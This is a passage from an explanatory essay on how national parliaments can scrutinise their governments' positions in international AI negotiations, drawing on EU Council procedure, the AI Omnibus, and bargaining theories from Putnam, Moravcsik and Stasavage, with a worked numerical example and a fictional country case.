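# Can National Legislatures Scrutinise Their Governments' Positions in International AI Negotiations?

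## How governments negotiate on AI and where legislatures come in

Parliamentary scrutiny of international negotiations means that a legislature examines what its government proposes, does or agrees to in talks with other governments, and has some means of holding it to account. In most democracies, the executive (the government and its officials) negotiates. The legislature votes on some of the results, asks questions about others, and learns of many only once they are public.

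Governments have only regularly negotiated over artificial intelligence in the past few years. They do so in the European Union, at the United Nations, at leaders' summits and between the public bodies that test advanced models. These talks produce laws, treaties and promises, and a legislature's control over its ministers and officials depends heavily on which of these they agree to.

### Three kinds of outcome

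National parliaments do not vote on EU regulations. Ministers and the European Parliament adopt them jointly, and they then apply in every member state without any national act. In June 2026 the EU adopted one such regulation, the AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, its general law on AI from 2024. It postponed the act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press notice on the final vote, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. A national parliament that dislikes a regulation's content has to work mainly through its own minister, who is one of 27 ministers.

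A treaty binds a state only after ratification, the act by which the state commits itself to a text it has signed. In many countries the executive needs the legislature's approval to ratify, so the legislature may hold a veto, though it votes after the negotiators have closed the text. The current AI example is the framework convention on AI and human rights drawn up in the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories as of October 2026, of which only the EU had ratified.

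Governments also agree to declarations, memoranda and commitments that create no legal duty. According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, 91 countries and international organisations endorsed one such text, the declaration from the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. A government can usually endorse a non-binding text without consulting its legislature. Members can still question the minister afterwards, hold a debate, or refuse to fund what the government promised.

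### From first instruction to implementation

A government's position goes through similar stages whatever form the outcome takes. The executive drafts instructions, officials negotiate, ministers or leaders decide, someone signs, and someone then has to implement the result. Neither EU law nor a summit declaration goes through national ratification.

A government's negotiating position, or mandate, is what it instructs its negotiators to seek, accept or refuse. *The Politics and Practices of COREPER I* (Williams, 2024) describes how these positions are drafted. Williams was the UK's last deputy ambassador to the EU, from 2017 to 2020. An ambassador can pursue three main objectives at most. Before the meeting, she agrees with the ministries at home where she may compromise and what she must defend, and ministers personally approve the most sensitive points. One colleague told Williams that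 the really difficult negotiations were with his own government.

A legislature has the most room for influence while the negotiating instructions are still a draft. It can hold hearings, publish recommendations and question the minister. In a mandating system, a parliamentary committee also approves or sets the minister's position before an EU meeting. In a document-based system, the parliament examines EU proposals but does not instruct the minister for each meeting. Even at this early stage, someone else has usually written the text under negotiation. In the EU, the European Commission writes it. *Parliamentary scrutiny of European Union legislation*, a 2016 study by Munro, White and Borjes for the Institute for Government in London, concluded that the window for influence is in the Council's working groups or earlier, while the Commission is drafting.

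National parliaments have one way to object directly to the Commission. Within eight weeks of receiving a proposal, each can argue that the EU should leave the matter to its member states, and if a third of them do so, the Commission must review the proposal. The procedure covers only who should legislate, so a parliament cannot use it to object that a proposed EU law on AI is too weak.

Most of the text takes shape in talks between officials. In the Council, the EU body where member states' ministers negotiate and adopt laws, a proposal goes first to one of more than 150 working parties, where national experts go through it line by line for weeks or months. Issues they cannot settle go to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors. AI is handled by Coreper I, the one of its two formations in which the deputy ambassadors sit. The deputies can negotiate on behalf of their governments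 and usually meet at least once a week, according to the Council of the EU's *Coreper I*.

Coreper I meets in private, and Williams reports that only the ambassadors, their closest aides and the attachés from their missions may attend, not experts from the capitals. By convention nobody reports the discussion, so that governments can try out concessions without facing political consequences at home. During this phase a legislature can ask its government for drafts and briefings, and in some countries it can have the government enter a scrutiny reserve, a formal notice that the government cannot commit itself until its parliament has finished examining the proposal. A legislature will struggle to undo a concession that the government's negotiators have already traded, because the other side will want its own concession back.

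When ministers meet to decide, they debate only part of the agenda. The Council of the EU's *Council meetings explained* distinguishes "B" items, which ministers debate, from "A" items, which they are expected to approve without debate because Coreper has finished its work on them. About two-thirds of items are "A" items, though any government can ask to reopen one. The public can watch the Council's legislative votes and debates live, but changes are least likely at this stage.

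The usual voting rule is the qualified majority. A proposal from the Commission passes if at least 55 per cent of member states (15 of 27) vote for it and those states hold at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Opponents can therefore stop it either by keeping the number of supporters below 15 or by assembling at least four states that together hold more than 35 per cent of the population. An abstention counts as a vote against, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35 per cent of the population but could not block a law on their own, because they are only three states. The EU adopts about 80 per cent of its laws by this rule, and according to Williams, over 90 per cent of Coreper I's files fall under it.

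Even if a national parliament binds its minister to vote no and the minister does so, the law may still pass if enough other governments vote for it.

The AI Omnibus took a little over seven months to go through this process. The Commission submitted it on 19 November 2025, and on 13 March 2026 ambassadors rather than ministers adopted the member states' common position, as Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* reports. Cyprus, which held the Council's rotating presidency, then negotiated for all 27 governments in the trilogue, the informal talks in which the Council, the European Parliament and the Commission strike a deal. The ambassadors approved the result on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). The European Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European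 Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). In a note of 22 June, published as the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Council's secretariat proposed that ministers approve the text as an "A" item, which they did on 29 June. A national parliament that waited until just before that meeting to question its minister would have done so about three and a half months after the common position was adopted.

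Another file is now midway through this sequence. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their position on the "data omnibus", which would open personal data to AI training, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org. A national parliament that objects can still press its government over how far the Council should yield to the European Parliament, but the Council's opening position is fixed unless the governments choose to revisit it.

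Summit texts reach leaders in much the same condition. Officials had a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration before any country had endorsed it. A copy circulated inside the EU as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration 2026* (2026), with "A", "B" and "C" in place of the names of the endorsing countries.

**Signature and ratification.** The presidents of the European Parliament and the Council sign an EU law, which takes effect without the approval of national parliaments. Signing a treaty fixes its text. After that, the legislature can usually approve or reject the treaty, and can sometimes attach conditions if the treaty allows them. It generally cannot make the executive ratify faster. The United Kingdom signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024 and had not ratified it two years later.

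Legislatures regain some of their ordinary powers when governments carry out what they have agreed. The AI Omnibus gives national authorities until 2 August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which firms can try out AI systems. A parliament can decide how much money and staff those authorities have, but it cannot move the deadline. Non-binding instruments are harder to follow at this stage because the work is spread across different bodies. In the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), adopted at Évian in June, the leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI further, and a group of cyber experts to share information about the newest models. A parliamentary science committee that has followed AI for years may find that none of these people normally appears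 before it.

### Who speaks for a country

The seven main forums of late 2026 differ a good deal in the rank of the people who speak for governments. Prime ministers and presidents attend the G7, and heads of state and ministers attend the AI summits, the next of which is in Geneva in 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, drew representatives of mixed rank. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke for the United States and a director-general of the Commission for the EU. Below that level, the AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have a network now called the International Network for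 Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK chairs it, and the US, the EU and France belong to it, as a minister told the House of Lords in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Forum | Subject in late 2026 | Who speaks for a country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Data omnibus; applying the amended AI Act | Minister in the Council, deputy ambassador in Coreper, officials in working parties | EU law |
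| Council of Europe | Signing and ratifying the AI convention | Diplomats and ministry experts; a minister or ambassador signs | Treaty |
| G7 | Follow-up to Évian on frontier AI | President or prime minister, then finance ministers, central bankers and cyber experts | Non-binding |
| AI summits | Preparing Geneva 2027 | Head of state or government, or a minister | Non-binding |
| UN Global Dialogue | Second session, New York, May 2027 | Ministers, ambassadors or senior officials | Non-binding |
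| Network of AI institutes | Measuring what advanced models can do, and their risks | Institute staff and officials | Non-binding |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Rules for weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention | Disarmament ambassadors, with defence and foreign ministry officials | Still under negotiation |

Other bodies are also forming, which adds to what a legislature would have to watch. Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that signed the agreement to set up the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, and 24 signatories of Pax Silica, a US-led arrangement on chip and AI supply chains based on a non-binding declaration.

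National legislators have no negotiating seat at any of these forums, although in the EU, members of the European Parliament do negotiate laws in the trilogue. At Évian the French hosts invited the heads of AI companies to a working lunch with the leaders. Parliamentarians were in Geneva for the Global Dialogue, but at separate sessions that the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association ran with the Inter-Parliamentary Union and the UN Development Programme. There they could compare ways of overseeing their governments, but they had no say in what those governments put forward.

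### Why legislatures delegate

Legislatures have mostly agreed to this arrangement, for sensible reasons, rather than being shut out by executives.

Volume is one of them. Coreper I has around 200 files open at any time, and Williams recalls that its members must be ready to spend an hour on whether a clause should say "would", "could" or "should". No committee of elected members could do that across every subject and still do its other work. Bargaining also requires some privacy, because a parliament that publishes its government's fallback position tells the other 26 governments how far they can push. Scrutiny brings members little reward. Munro and colleagues interviewed 29 parliamentarians, officials and academics from seven European legislatures, and heard repeatedly that EU scrutiny is technical and hard to connect with voters' concerns, and that its results are hard to show.

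The legislature delegates negotiation to the executive and accepts that it cannot check everything the executive does. Political scientists call this a principal–agent relationship, in which the principal (here the legislature) relies on an agent (the executive) that has better information and may have somewhat different aims. The executive can withhold information, for instance that a better deal was on offer, or act in the negotiating room in ways the legislature never sees. Closer monitoring reduces both risks, but it takes up time that the legislature meant to save by delegating.

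Some evidence suggests that governments' aims on AI differ from those of other groups. In the written consultations before the Global Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. People who write to a UN consultation are not a representative sample of voters, so this is weak evidence about what any one parliament wants, but it gives a parliament reason to ask whether its government's aims match its own.

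The gap in knowledge between the executive and the legislature is also unusually wide. The UK's AI Security Institute shares information with its counterparts abroad on what frontier models can do, especially where national security is at stake, and members of parliament can expect to see little of it. The executive itself depends on AI companies for information. In the United States, a June 2026 presidential order set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Legislators trying to judge the value of a minister's AI safety commitment, a promise about testing, limiting or securing advanced systems, may therefore have to rely on information that the government itself got from the companies.

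### Four tests of meaningful scrutiny

Because legislatures cannot avoid delegating negotiation, they should be judged by whether their scrutiny can make a difference, not by whether they negotiate. Four tests help to assess this.

**Timing.** The legislature needs the draft text or the government's position while the government can still change that position without too much difficulty. Receiving it before the formal vote is not enough. The Austrian parliament's register lists the AI Omnibus mandate under the title of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Council's secretariat produced the document on 12 March 2026, and the parliament received it on 13 March, the day of the Coreper meeting, which was due to start at ten in the morning. By shortly after noon London time the ambassadors had endorsed the position, and MLex's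 *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026) mentions a last-minute exception for law enforcement that still had to be added. The register also lists a notice of the meeting dated 5 March, and members who had followed earlier drafts would probably have recognised most of the mandate, but anyone who waited for the decisive version had only a couple of hours to respond.

Judgement means that legislators, with whatever help they have, can work out what a text would do and what else the government might have sought. For AI, this includes being able to tell whether a promise to test models "for severe risks" obliges anybody to run a particular test or act on the result. The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026) reports that participants at the Geneva sessions discussed the fact that many parliaments,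 particularly in developing countries, lack the expertise to question such technology.

If the executive ignores the legislature's view, the legislature can make it lose something it values, such as a vote, time, money or a minister's reputation. A threat is enough if ministers believe it.

**Trace.** Someone can show that the legislature changed what the government sought, accepted or refused. This test is the hardest to satisfy and the easiest to misread. A careful minister may drop an unpopular demand before any committee complains, so the legislature can have influence without leaving evidence of it. Other governments, companies and campaigners may also have pushed for the same change, which makes the legislature's effect hard to isolate. Failing this test therefore doesn't show that the legislature had no influence.

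A parliament can pass any combination of these tests and fail the rest. One that rejects a treaty it has not understood imposes serious consequences but shows no judgement. Parliaments probably more often have the opposite problem, where they show good judgement but it has little consequence, as a hypothetical case illustrates.

Suppose the AI security institute of the fictional country of Lorvania is negotiating a joint statement on model testing with eight counterparts, to be published in June. On 1 March, three months ahead, the minister sends the draft to the parliament's science committee, which has capable staff and takes evidence from four researchers. The committee correctly notes that the draft commits the institutes to testing new models "where practicable" and does not cover testing before release. In April it publishes a clear report recommending that Lorvania insist on testing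 before release and stay out of the statement otherwise.

In May the minister thanks the committee and promises to consider its views. The statement is non-binding, so no vote is required. The government's majority controls the timetable and does not schedule a debate. Parliament had already approved the institute's budget the previous autumn. The final statement, issued in June, provides for the institutes to test models "where practicable, and before release where the developer agrees".

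The committee's chair claims a partial victory. But another country had proposed those words in February, before the committee saw the draft, and the record of the talks is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Lorvania's negotiators supported them, opposed them or said nothing. The minister would have faced no consequences for ignoring the committee's report. If the committee had been able to withhold part of the institute's budget until the minister disclosed what Lorvania had asked for and when, it would have had both leverage over the minister and a way to look for evidence of its own influence.

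## Three views of what legislative scrutiny can achieve

Lorvania's minister could disregard the science committee because doing so had no consequences. Political scientists disagree about how many real ministers have the same freedom. Some argue that negotiators work out what their legislature will accept long before it votes, so the legislature shapes agreements without ever rejecting one. Others argue that negotiating abroad weakens a legislature's control over its ministers. Diplomats and some bargaining theorists worry instead that a legislature that watches too closely will leave its country with a worse agreement, or with none.

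Most of the evidence for these views comes from trade, arms control, economic policy and the EU. The arguments apply to AI only if the conditions they rely on are also present in AI negotiations.

### Negotiators plan for the vote at home

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the American political scientist Robert Putnam pictured a national leader at two tables at once. Foreign leaders sit at one, and party and parliamentary figures, ministries, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the other. A concession that makes sense abroad can damage the leader politically at home. Putnam called this a two-level game.

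He split negotiation into two stages for analysis. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and each then takes it home for ratification. He used that word loosely, for any decision at home without which the deal cannot take effect, such as a parliamentary vote or the cooperation of trade unions with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund. Because every party has to approve the same text, the choice at home is yes or no, and an amendment counts as a rejection unless the other governments accept it too.

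Putnam called the set of agreements that would survive such a yes-or-no decision the "win-set". The argument for legislative influence is that a deal can hold only if it falls inside every party's win-set, and that negotiators who sign something outside their own find that foreign governments trust their promises less. On this view, negotiators find out beforehand what the legislature will accept, and avoid signing anything else.

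US trade policy is Putnam's clearest illustration. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators promised to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of valuing certain imports for customs duty, but Congress failed to approve the change. Putnam called this "involuntary defection", in which a government breaks its word because it cannot win approval at home. The Trade Act of 1974 then guaranteed foreign partners a yes-or-no vote in Congress. It also set up committees of private-sector interests to talk to the negotiators during the bargaining.

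If Putnam is right, a legislature may have the most influence where it never votes an agreement down, because governments drop demands it would reject early on or never open the talks. Members then see only texts they are content to pass.

The constraint can also help the negotiator. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a negotiator's power often rests on a "manifest inability to make concessions". In Putnam's version, the negotiator says that an offer is attractive but would never get through at home. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US Secretary of State repeatedly told the Panamanians that any treaty had to satisfy 67 senators, and President Carter wrote to Panama's leader that further American concessions would put the treaty at risk. A diplomat who represents an entrenched dictatorship cannot make this claim convincingly.

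The tactic works best when the partner believes the deal on the table will certainly pass and a slightly less favourable one will certainly fail. Before the 1978 Bonn economic summit, Carter sent Senator Byrd to see the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, who came away persuaded that Carter could not lift controls on US oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981.

#### A worked example

Suppose two countries are negotiating a rule on how developers must test AI models before release. The rule's strictness can range from 0 to 10. The existing rule is at 2 and will remain in force if the talks fail. Everyone prefers rules closer to their own ideal and accepts any deal that is at least as close to it as the existing rule.

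| | Ideal | Distance from the status quo (2) | Deals they accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 5 | 3 | 2 to 8 |
| Legislature | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 5 |
| Foreign partner | 9 | 7 | 2 to 10 |

If the government can conclude the agreement alone, the strictest possible deal is 8. The government prefers 5, but 8 is no worse for it than failure, and a partner in a strong position can push it most of the way to 8. If the legislature must approve the deal, anything above 5 will fail, so the limit drops to 5. Both negotiators prefer stricter deals up to that limit, so they have no reason to agree to a less strict one.

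The government benefits greatly from its legislature's vote, because the partner can no longer push it past its own ideal of 5. The legislature gains less, because a rule of 5 is exactly as far from its ideal of 3.5 as the status quo is. The vote has only protected it from a rule of 8. If the government had had the stronger bargaining position from the start, it would have got 5 anyway and the vote would have made no difference.

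The result depends on several assumptions, and each can fail in practice.

There has to be a real vote. If the two governments publish the same testing rule as a joint declaration that needs no approval, the limit goes back to 8.

The legislature also has to want a weaker rule than the government does. Legislators who share the government's ideal of 5 will, like the government, accept anything up to 8. Legislators who want a stricter rule, say 7, will accept everything on the scale above 2. They cannot credibly threaten to reject a feeble deal of 3, because they still prefer 3 to 2. A ratification vote therefore gives leverage to a legislature that fears its government will go too far, but very little to one that wants stricter AI rules than its government does.

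Members must understand the text. If they mistake a rule of 7 for a rule of 4, they will approve a deal they would otherwise have rejected, and if they make the opposite mistake, they will reject a deal they would have liked.

Finally, the partner must believe the threat. A partner who expects the legislature to give way may hold out for 8. If the government then signs and the legislature refuses, the rule stays at 2. This risk is real because governments judge each other's politics badly. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about domestic politics abroad.

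What members will accept also depends on the status quo. If they come to think that failure would weaken the existing rule to 1, they will accept anything up to 6, so a government that can frighten its legislature about the consequences of failure gains more freedom to negotiate. If members are happy with the rule at 2, no stricter deal can pass. Schelling himself warned that a negotiator with an immovable position risks stalemate.

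#### Does this travel beyond Washington?

Much of Putnam's evidence about legislatures comes from the United States, where 34 of 100 senators can block a treaty and the president does not need the Senate's day-to-day support to stay in office. In most parliamentary systems, the governing parties control the chamber and keep the minister in office. Putnam accepted that strong discipline in the governing party enlarges the win-set, because the negotiator can expect backing for a wider range of deals. A minister with a secure majority may therefore have no reason to expect the legislature to reject a deal.

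A legislature's influence is also limited to blocking deals, because it can't conclude one that its leader opposes. On Putnam's reading of the Versailles Treaty, about 80 per cent of the American public and the Senate would have accepted it in 1919 with certain reservations, and Britain and France could have accepted those reservations. President Wilson refused to, and the United States never ratified the treaty. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archives on the Vietnam peace talks to challenge Putnam's whole theory, although a single wartime case is weak evidence about legislatures in general.

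Putnam's defenders can reply that majorities are often less secure than they look. Minority governments and quarrelling coalitions are common, and backbenchers can warn a minister privately. Hagemann, Bailer and Herzog (2019) allow for this in *Signals to their parliaments?*, a study of EU Council votes, by expecting ministers under pressure at home to send more signals to their parliaments than ministers with comfortable majorities. The defenders can also say that their theory predicts an absence of defeats. It does, but defeats would also be absent if the parliament were powerless. To tell the two apart, one needs cases where governments that face stronger parliaments take different positions.

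### International negotiation strengthens the executive

Putnam's leading case can also be read as a leader escaping control at home. At Bonn, Schmidt agreed to stimulate the German economy by 1 per cent of national income. He was publicly reluctant to the end but privately favoured the stimulus, and the summit helped him get past the finance ministry, his coalition partner and the central bank, which stood in the way. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State* (1994), thinks this is the normal case. In his view, executives may sometimes want to "tie their hands" to bargain harder, as Schelling suggested, but they care more about politics at home and so have a stronger motive to "cut slack" by loosening the limits that legislatures and interest groups place on them.

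Moravcsik starts from the same principal–agent relationship that explains why legislatures delegate. To control a minister, people at home need a procedure for blocking or punishing the minister's actions and must know enough to judge them. He divides these requirements into four resources (initiative, institutions, information and ideas) and argues that negotiation abroad shifts all four towards the executive.

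Initiative is the power to decide what gets considered. Only ministers and their officials can make proposals in international negotiations, and they can block one there without a debate at home. They also choose which agreement to bring back. In the worked example, the legislature would prefer 3.5 but will approve anything up to 5, so a government that controls the offer brings back a 5. Putnam's theory and Moravcsik's both give this result, but they differ in whether they emphasise the 8 that the legislature prevented or the 3.5 that it never had a chance to vote for.

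Institutions are the procedures for making a decision binding. The executive presents a treaty as take it or leave it, and renegotiation is slow and risky. EU regulations need no vote at home. EU directives require member states to adopt their own measures to put them into effect, but Moravcsik reports that France's National Assembly considered only 8 per cent of them. Opponents can then only punish the government at the next election, and few voters will abandon a party they otherwise support over one international agreement.

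Some agreements avoid procedure altogether because they are "soft law", which needs no ratification. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that governments may choose informality to avoid ratification, either because domestic constraints would make a formal body impossible or because their negotiators want to keep their autonomy. They may also choose it because it suits the problem, so the fact that most AI agreements are non-binding doesn't show that ministers were avoiding their parliaments.

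Information matters because members usually cannot see what the other governments would have accepted, so ministers can take credit for successes and blame foreigners for unpopular decisions. In 1984 the French government wanted to cut steel production. According to Moravcsik, its representative in Brussels privately told the European Commission that France wanted to dismiss 3,000 workers around Longwy and that the Commission should see to it. The government then presented the cuts as European policy, which could have led members of the French parliament to wrongly blame Brussels.

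By ideas, Moravcsik means the justifications a government can draw on. Once several leaders have presented a policy as necessary for "Europe", opponents in one country find it hard to argue that it is merely their own government's preference. Something similar could happen when ministers defend a summit text as a condition of belonging to the group of countries that take AI seriously.

Majority voting in the Council may strengthen ministers in the same way, although it means they can be outvoted. A national parliament can no longer block a law by controlling one minister. Moravcsik cites the Thatcher government, which accepted more majority voting in the 1980s partly because it made protectionist pressure in the House of Commons easier to resist.

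EU scholars called the overall effect "deparliamentarisation", meaning that national parliaments lose power to their own governments as decisions move to the European level. Moravcsik thought that European integration had almost entirely eroded parliamentary control over everyday EU legislation, even in Britain and Germany, where parliaments were relatively influential. *Europeanization of National Parliaments* (Auel, 2015) treats the changes in parliaments as part of "Europeanization", the ways European integration alters politics within the member states.

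Party loyalty makes the problem worse. Opposition members have a motive to make a minister answer but lack the votes to do it. The members who have the votes are mostly in the minister's own party or coalition, and they gain little by embarrassing their own side. Moravcsik notes that governing coalitions often see little short-term benefit in insisting on information.

But Moravcsik also argued that looser domestic control helps governments overcome narrow interests and reach agreements that bring common gains. If he is right, a legislature that won back full control might also hand power to the best-organised lobby in its own country.

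#### Parliaments did respond

Much has changed since Moravcsik wrote in 1994. Raunio (2017), in *Control and scrutiny*, says that national parliaments, long seen as victims of integration, have "successfully fought back". EU treaties gave them rights to information in the 1990s, and the Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, added a procedure for objecting to Commission proposals. Every national parliament in the EU now has a European affairs committee. Since 1999, the Council has also published far more about its legislative work, including how governments vote. Auel, Rozenberg and Tacea (2015), in *National parliaments are not the losers of EU integration*, compared parliaments across the EU and found them generally rather active, especially those with strong formal powers.

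But parliaments can be active without controlling their governments, as an early test of the Lisbon procedure illustrates. In May 2012, for the first time, enough parliaments objected to a Commission proposal to force the Commission to review it. The proposal, "Monti II", concerned the right to strike. De Wilde and Raunio (2015), in *Redirecting national parliaments*, doubt that this gave parliaments any more control over their governments. The push began in Denmark, where the government had already stated its opposition. Some governments suggested that their parliaments object, while Spain's prevented its parliament from doing so. The proposal would probably have failed anyway, since it had no consensus in the Council and faced significant opposition in the European Parliament.

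De Wilde and Raunio add that even the Danish and Finnish parliaments, among the strongest, struggle to keep up with events in Brussels, partly because the EU institutions now strike deals so quickly in trilogue. So Moravcsik's account of how much parliaments do is out of date, though it may still be right about how much ministers mind being scrutinised.

### Close scrutiny spoils the bargaining

Negotiators tend to disagree that more legislative control is better, though both Putnam and Moravcsik can give the impression that it is, at least for the legislature. Negotiators want room to try out concessions in private, because if an offer becomes public before the other side has matched it, the negotiator suffers the political damage and gets nothing in return.

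Publicity also changes how negotiators behave. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, used a game-theoretic model to compare public and private bargaining. Open talks make it easier to hold representatives to account, but they also encourage them to take tougher positions than the situation warrants, to look loyal to the people they represent, which raises the risk that talks break down.

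The testing rule illustrates how this happens. Suppose the foreign partner will not sign anything below 4. Everyone, including the legislature, would then accept a rule between 4 and 5. The government's negotiator has opened at 3.5 and told parliament so. In a private meeting, the negotiator learns that the partner's floor is 4 and moves to 4.5 within minutes. In an open meeting, members who do not know the partner's floor would see the same move as weakness or disloyalty, so a negotiator who cares about that impression stays at 3.5. The talks collapse without anyone having bad motives, and the rule stays at 2, which the legislature itself likes less than 4.5.

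Binding instructions can do harm even without an audience. Putnam gives an example with two possible agreements, A and B. Of the people whose approval the government needs, 45 per cent want A and would rather have no agreement than B. Another 45 per cent want B and would rather have no agreement than A. The last 10 per cent prefer B but would accept A. B beats A by 55 to 45, so a parliament that issues instructions before the talks will tell its minister to get B. If the other country will accept only A, the talks fail. A would also have passed by 55 to 45 against no agreement, so by choosing too early the parliament has prevented a deal it would have approved.

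A similar problem arises when specialists each guard their own subject. Putnam observes that the group with the greatest interest in an issue usually holds the most extreme position on it. In the Law of the Sea talks, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. If each group sets the national position on its own subject, the combined package is almost certain to be unacceptable abroad. The same could happen in AI negotiations if defence, justice and industry committees each set a firm limit on a different part of the same text.

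Speed is also a problem. Moravcsik, who is no advocate of secrecy, concedes that timely information is often of little use to parliaments because the terms change before members can discuss them and instruct their minister. The decisive version of the AI Omnibus mandate reached the Austrian parliament only hours before ambassadors endorsed it. A government that had to wait for its committee each time would often be left out of the deal. The Dutch government has complained that a scrutiny reserve weakened its negotiating position, and Van Gruisen and Crombez (2019), in *National parliamentary control and voting in the Council of the European Union*, report voting patterns consistent with Stasavage's theory.

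#### Secrecy from whom?

The problem with this argument is that secrecy protects bad deals as well as good ones. Putnam mentions the secret American plan to trade arms with Iran for hostages. Both governments seem to have wanted the deal, and the negotiations collapsed as soon as they became public. People who value secrecy can point out that publicity destroyed an agreement, but most people would say Congress should have had the chance to stop it.

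Governments can also keep their positions secret from the public without keeping them from legislators. Stasavage's argument concerns public bargaining, but a small committee can meet in private, learn the minister's fallback position and keep it confidential. And if Schelling is right, some limits help the negotiator because the other side can see them. Carter's position was stronger because the Panamanians knew he needed 67 senators' votes.

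Supporters of closed negotiations have a good argument against private briefings. A member who learns a fallback position in confidence cannot mention it in a debate or tell voters that the minister gave in too soon, so the minister faces little consequence from the member knowing it. Briefing more members also raises the chance of a leak.

The bargaining advantage Schelling describes also depends on the limit being fixed and clear. A parliament that keeps changing its demands, or whose real limit is impossible to guess, constrains its negotiator without adding much bargaining strength. On balance, this argument seems to count strongly against publishing fallback positions during talks and issuing rigid instructions early, but much less against giving members drafts or making ministers explain themselves after the talks end.

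### Watchdogs and public forums

A middle position holds that parliaments do better as watchdogs or public forums than as givers of mandates. It draws on Auel, Rozenberg and Tacea, who found that what parliaments do in EU affairs varies with the function they emphasise. A policy shaper tries to influence the government's position before the minister leaves to negotiate. A watchdog concentrates on making the minister account for what happened. A public forum debates the issue openly so that voters can see what the government wants and how the parties differ.

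De Wilde and Raunio give a reason for preferring the last two. They see controlling the government and connecting with citizens as a parliament's core functions, and they think members should spend their limited time on these. Formal objections to Commission proposals do little for either, in their view, not least because parliamentary staff do most of the work. They would move the effort to meetings of EU heads of government and to economic policy, where leaders settle matters that voters care about.

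Much of the negotiators' criticism does not apply to legislatures acting as watchdogs or forums, because neither role requires knowing the minister's fallback position during the talks. Both roles also directly address Moravcsik's problem, since public debate gives voters some of the knowledge they need to judge a minister. They work partly through anticipation, as in Putnam's theory. A minister who will have to defend a concession later may think harder before making it.

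The obvious weakness is that an explanation given after the deal cannot change it, so it fails the test of timing for that text. It may affect the next text, though, and in AI there usually is one. The EU amended its AI Act within two years of adopting it, and the AI summits keep producing new declarations. Members who make a minister explain the contents of the New Delhi declaration are also, in effect, preparing for the next summit, in Geneva.

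It is less certain that parliaments work as forums in practice. De Wilde and Raunio report that parliaments discuss the EU mainly in committees and reserve plenary debates for major matters such as treaty reform or the euro crisis. They also find that scrutiny before a decision produces less visible debates but clearer differences between the parties. Scrutiny afterwards gets more attention, but the parties tend to agree more, which leaves voters with less to choose between. A technical dispute over which models need testing might attract little attention and little disagreement between the parties.

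### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much a country should risk in negotiations for the sake of control at home. But much of it is about what ministers and legislators do, and evidence can help with that.

The three views disagree most basically about whether ministers act differently when a parliament has strong powers. On Putnam's account, ministers would seek and accept different things. Moravcsik would expect strong powers to change how ministers present a result more than the result itself. Stasavage's model suggests that ministers would take tougher positions and that more talks would fail. Researchers cannot tell which view is right just by counting committee meetings.

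The three views also differ on timing. Anticipation of a vote that the minister fears can influence the government's position even if members see the text late. Members' arguments can influence it only if they have the draft while it can still change. Defenders of parliaments think that rules such as the scrutiny reserve can secure that time, while sceptics think that governments treat the wait as a formality and negotiators think that it reduces their influence.

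As the worked example shows, a final vote on a treaty could influence its text by ruling out deals that members would reject. But the example also shows that a veto does little for members who want more than their government has negotiated, and a governing majority may never use it.

Putnam's argument is hardest to apply to non-binding deals. His broad notion of ratification partly covers them, since a promise to test models still needs money, staff and developers' cooperation. Moravcsik and Roger would expect ministers to welcome the lack of a formal vote. Most current AI forums produce only non-binding texts, so this may matter more for AI than for trade.

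Finally, the three views differ on whether legislators can understand and see enough to judge an agreement. Putnam's reasoning depends on members being able to tell an acceptable agreement from an unacceptable one. Moravcsik doubts that they have the information to do so, and the case for closed negotiations is partly a case for withholding some of it. With AI, even the full text of a testing commitment may not be enough, because members see few of the test results that would show what it is worth.

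## Whether committees and mandates change what ministers do in the EU

If any national parliament in the EU can steer its ministers, it should be Denmark's Folketing, which has the most formal power over EU policy in the data Hagemann and colleagues use. The Folketing set up a permanent European Affairs Committee after Denmark joined the European Economic Community in 1973. It was also the first parliament in Europe to make its government seek a negotiating mandate, according to the Danish Parliament's *The European Affairs Committee*.

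### How a Danish minister gets a mandate

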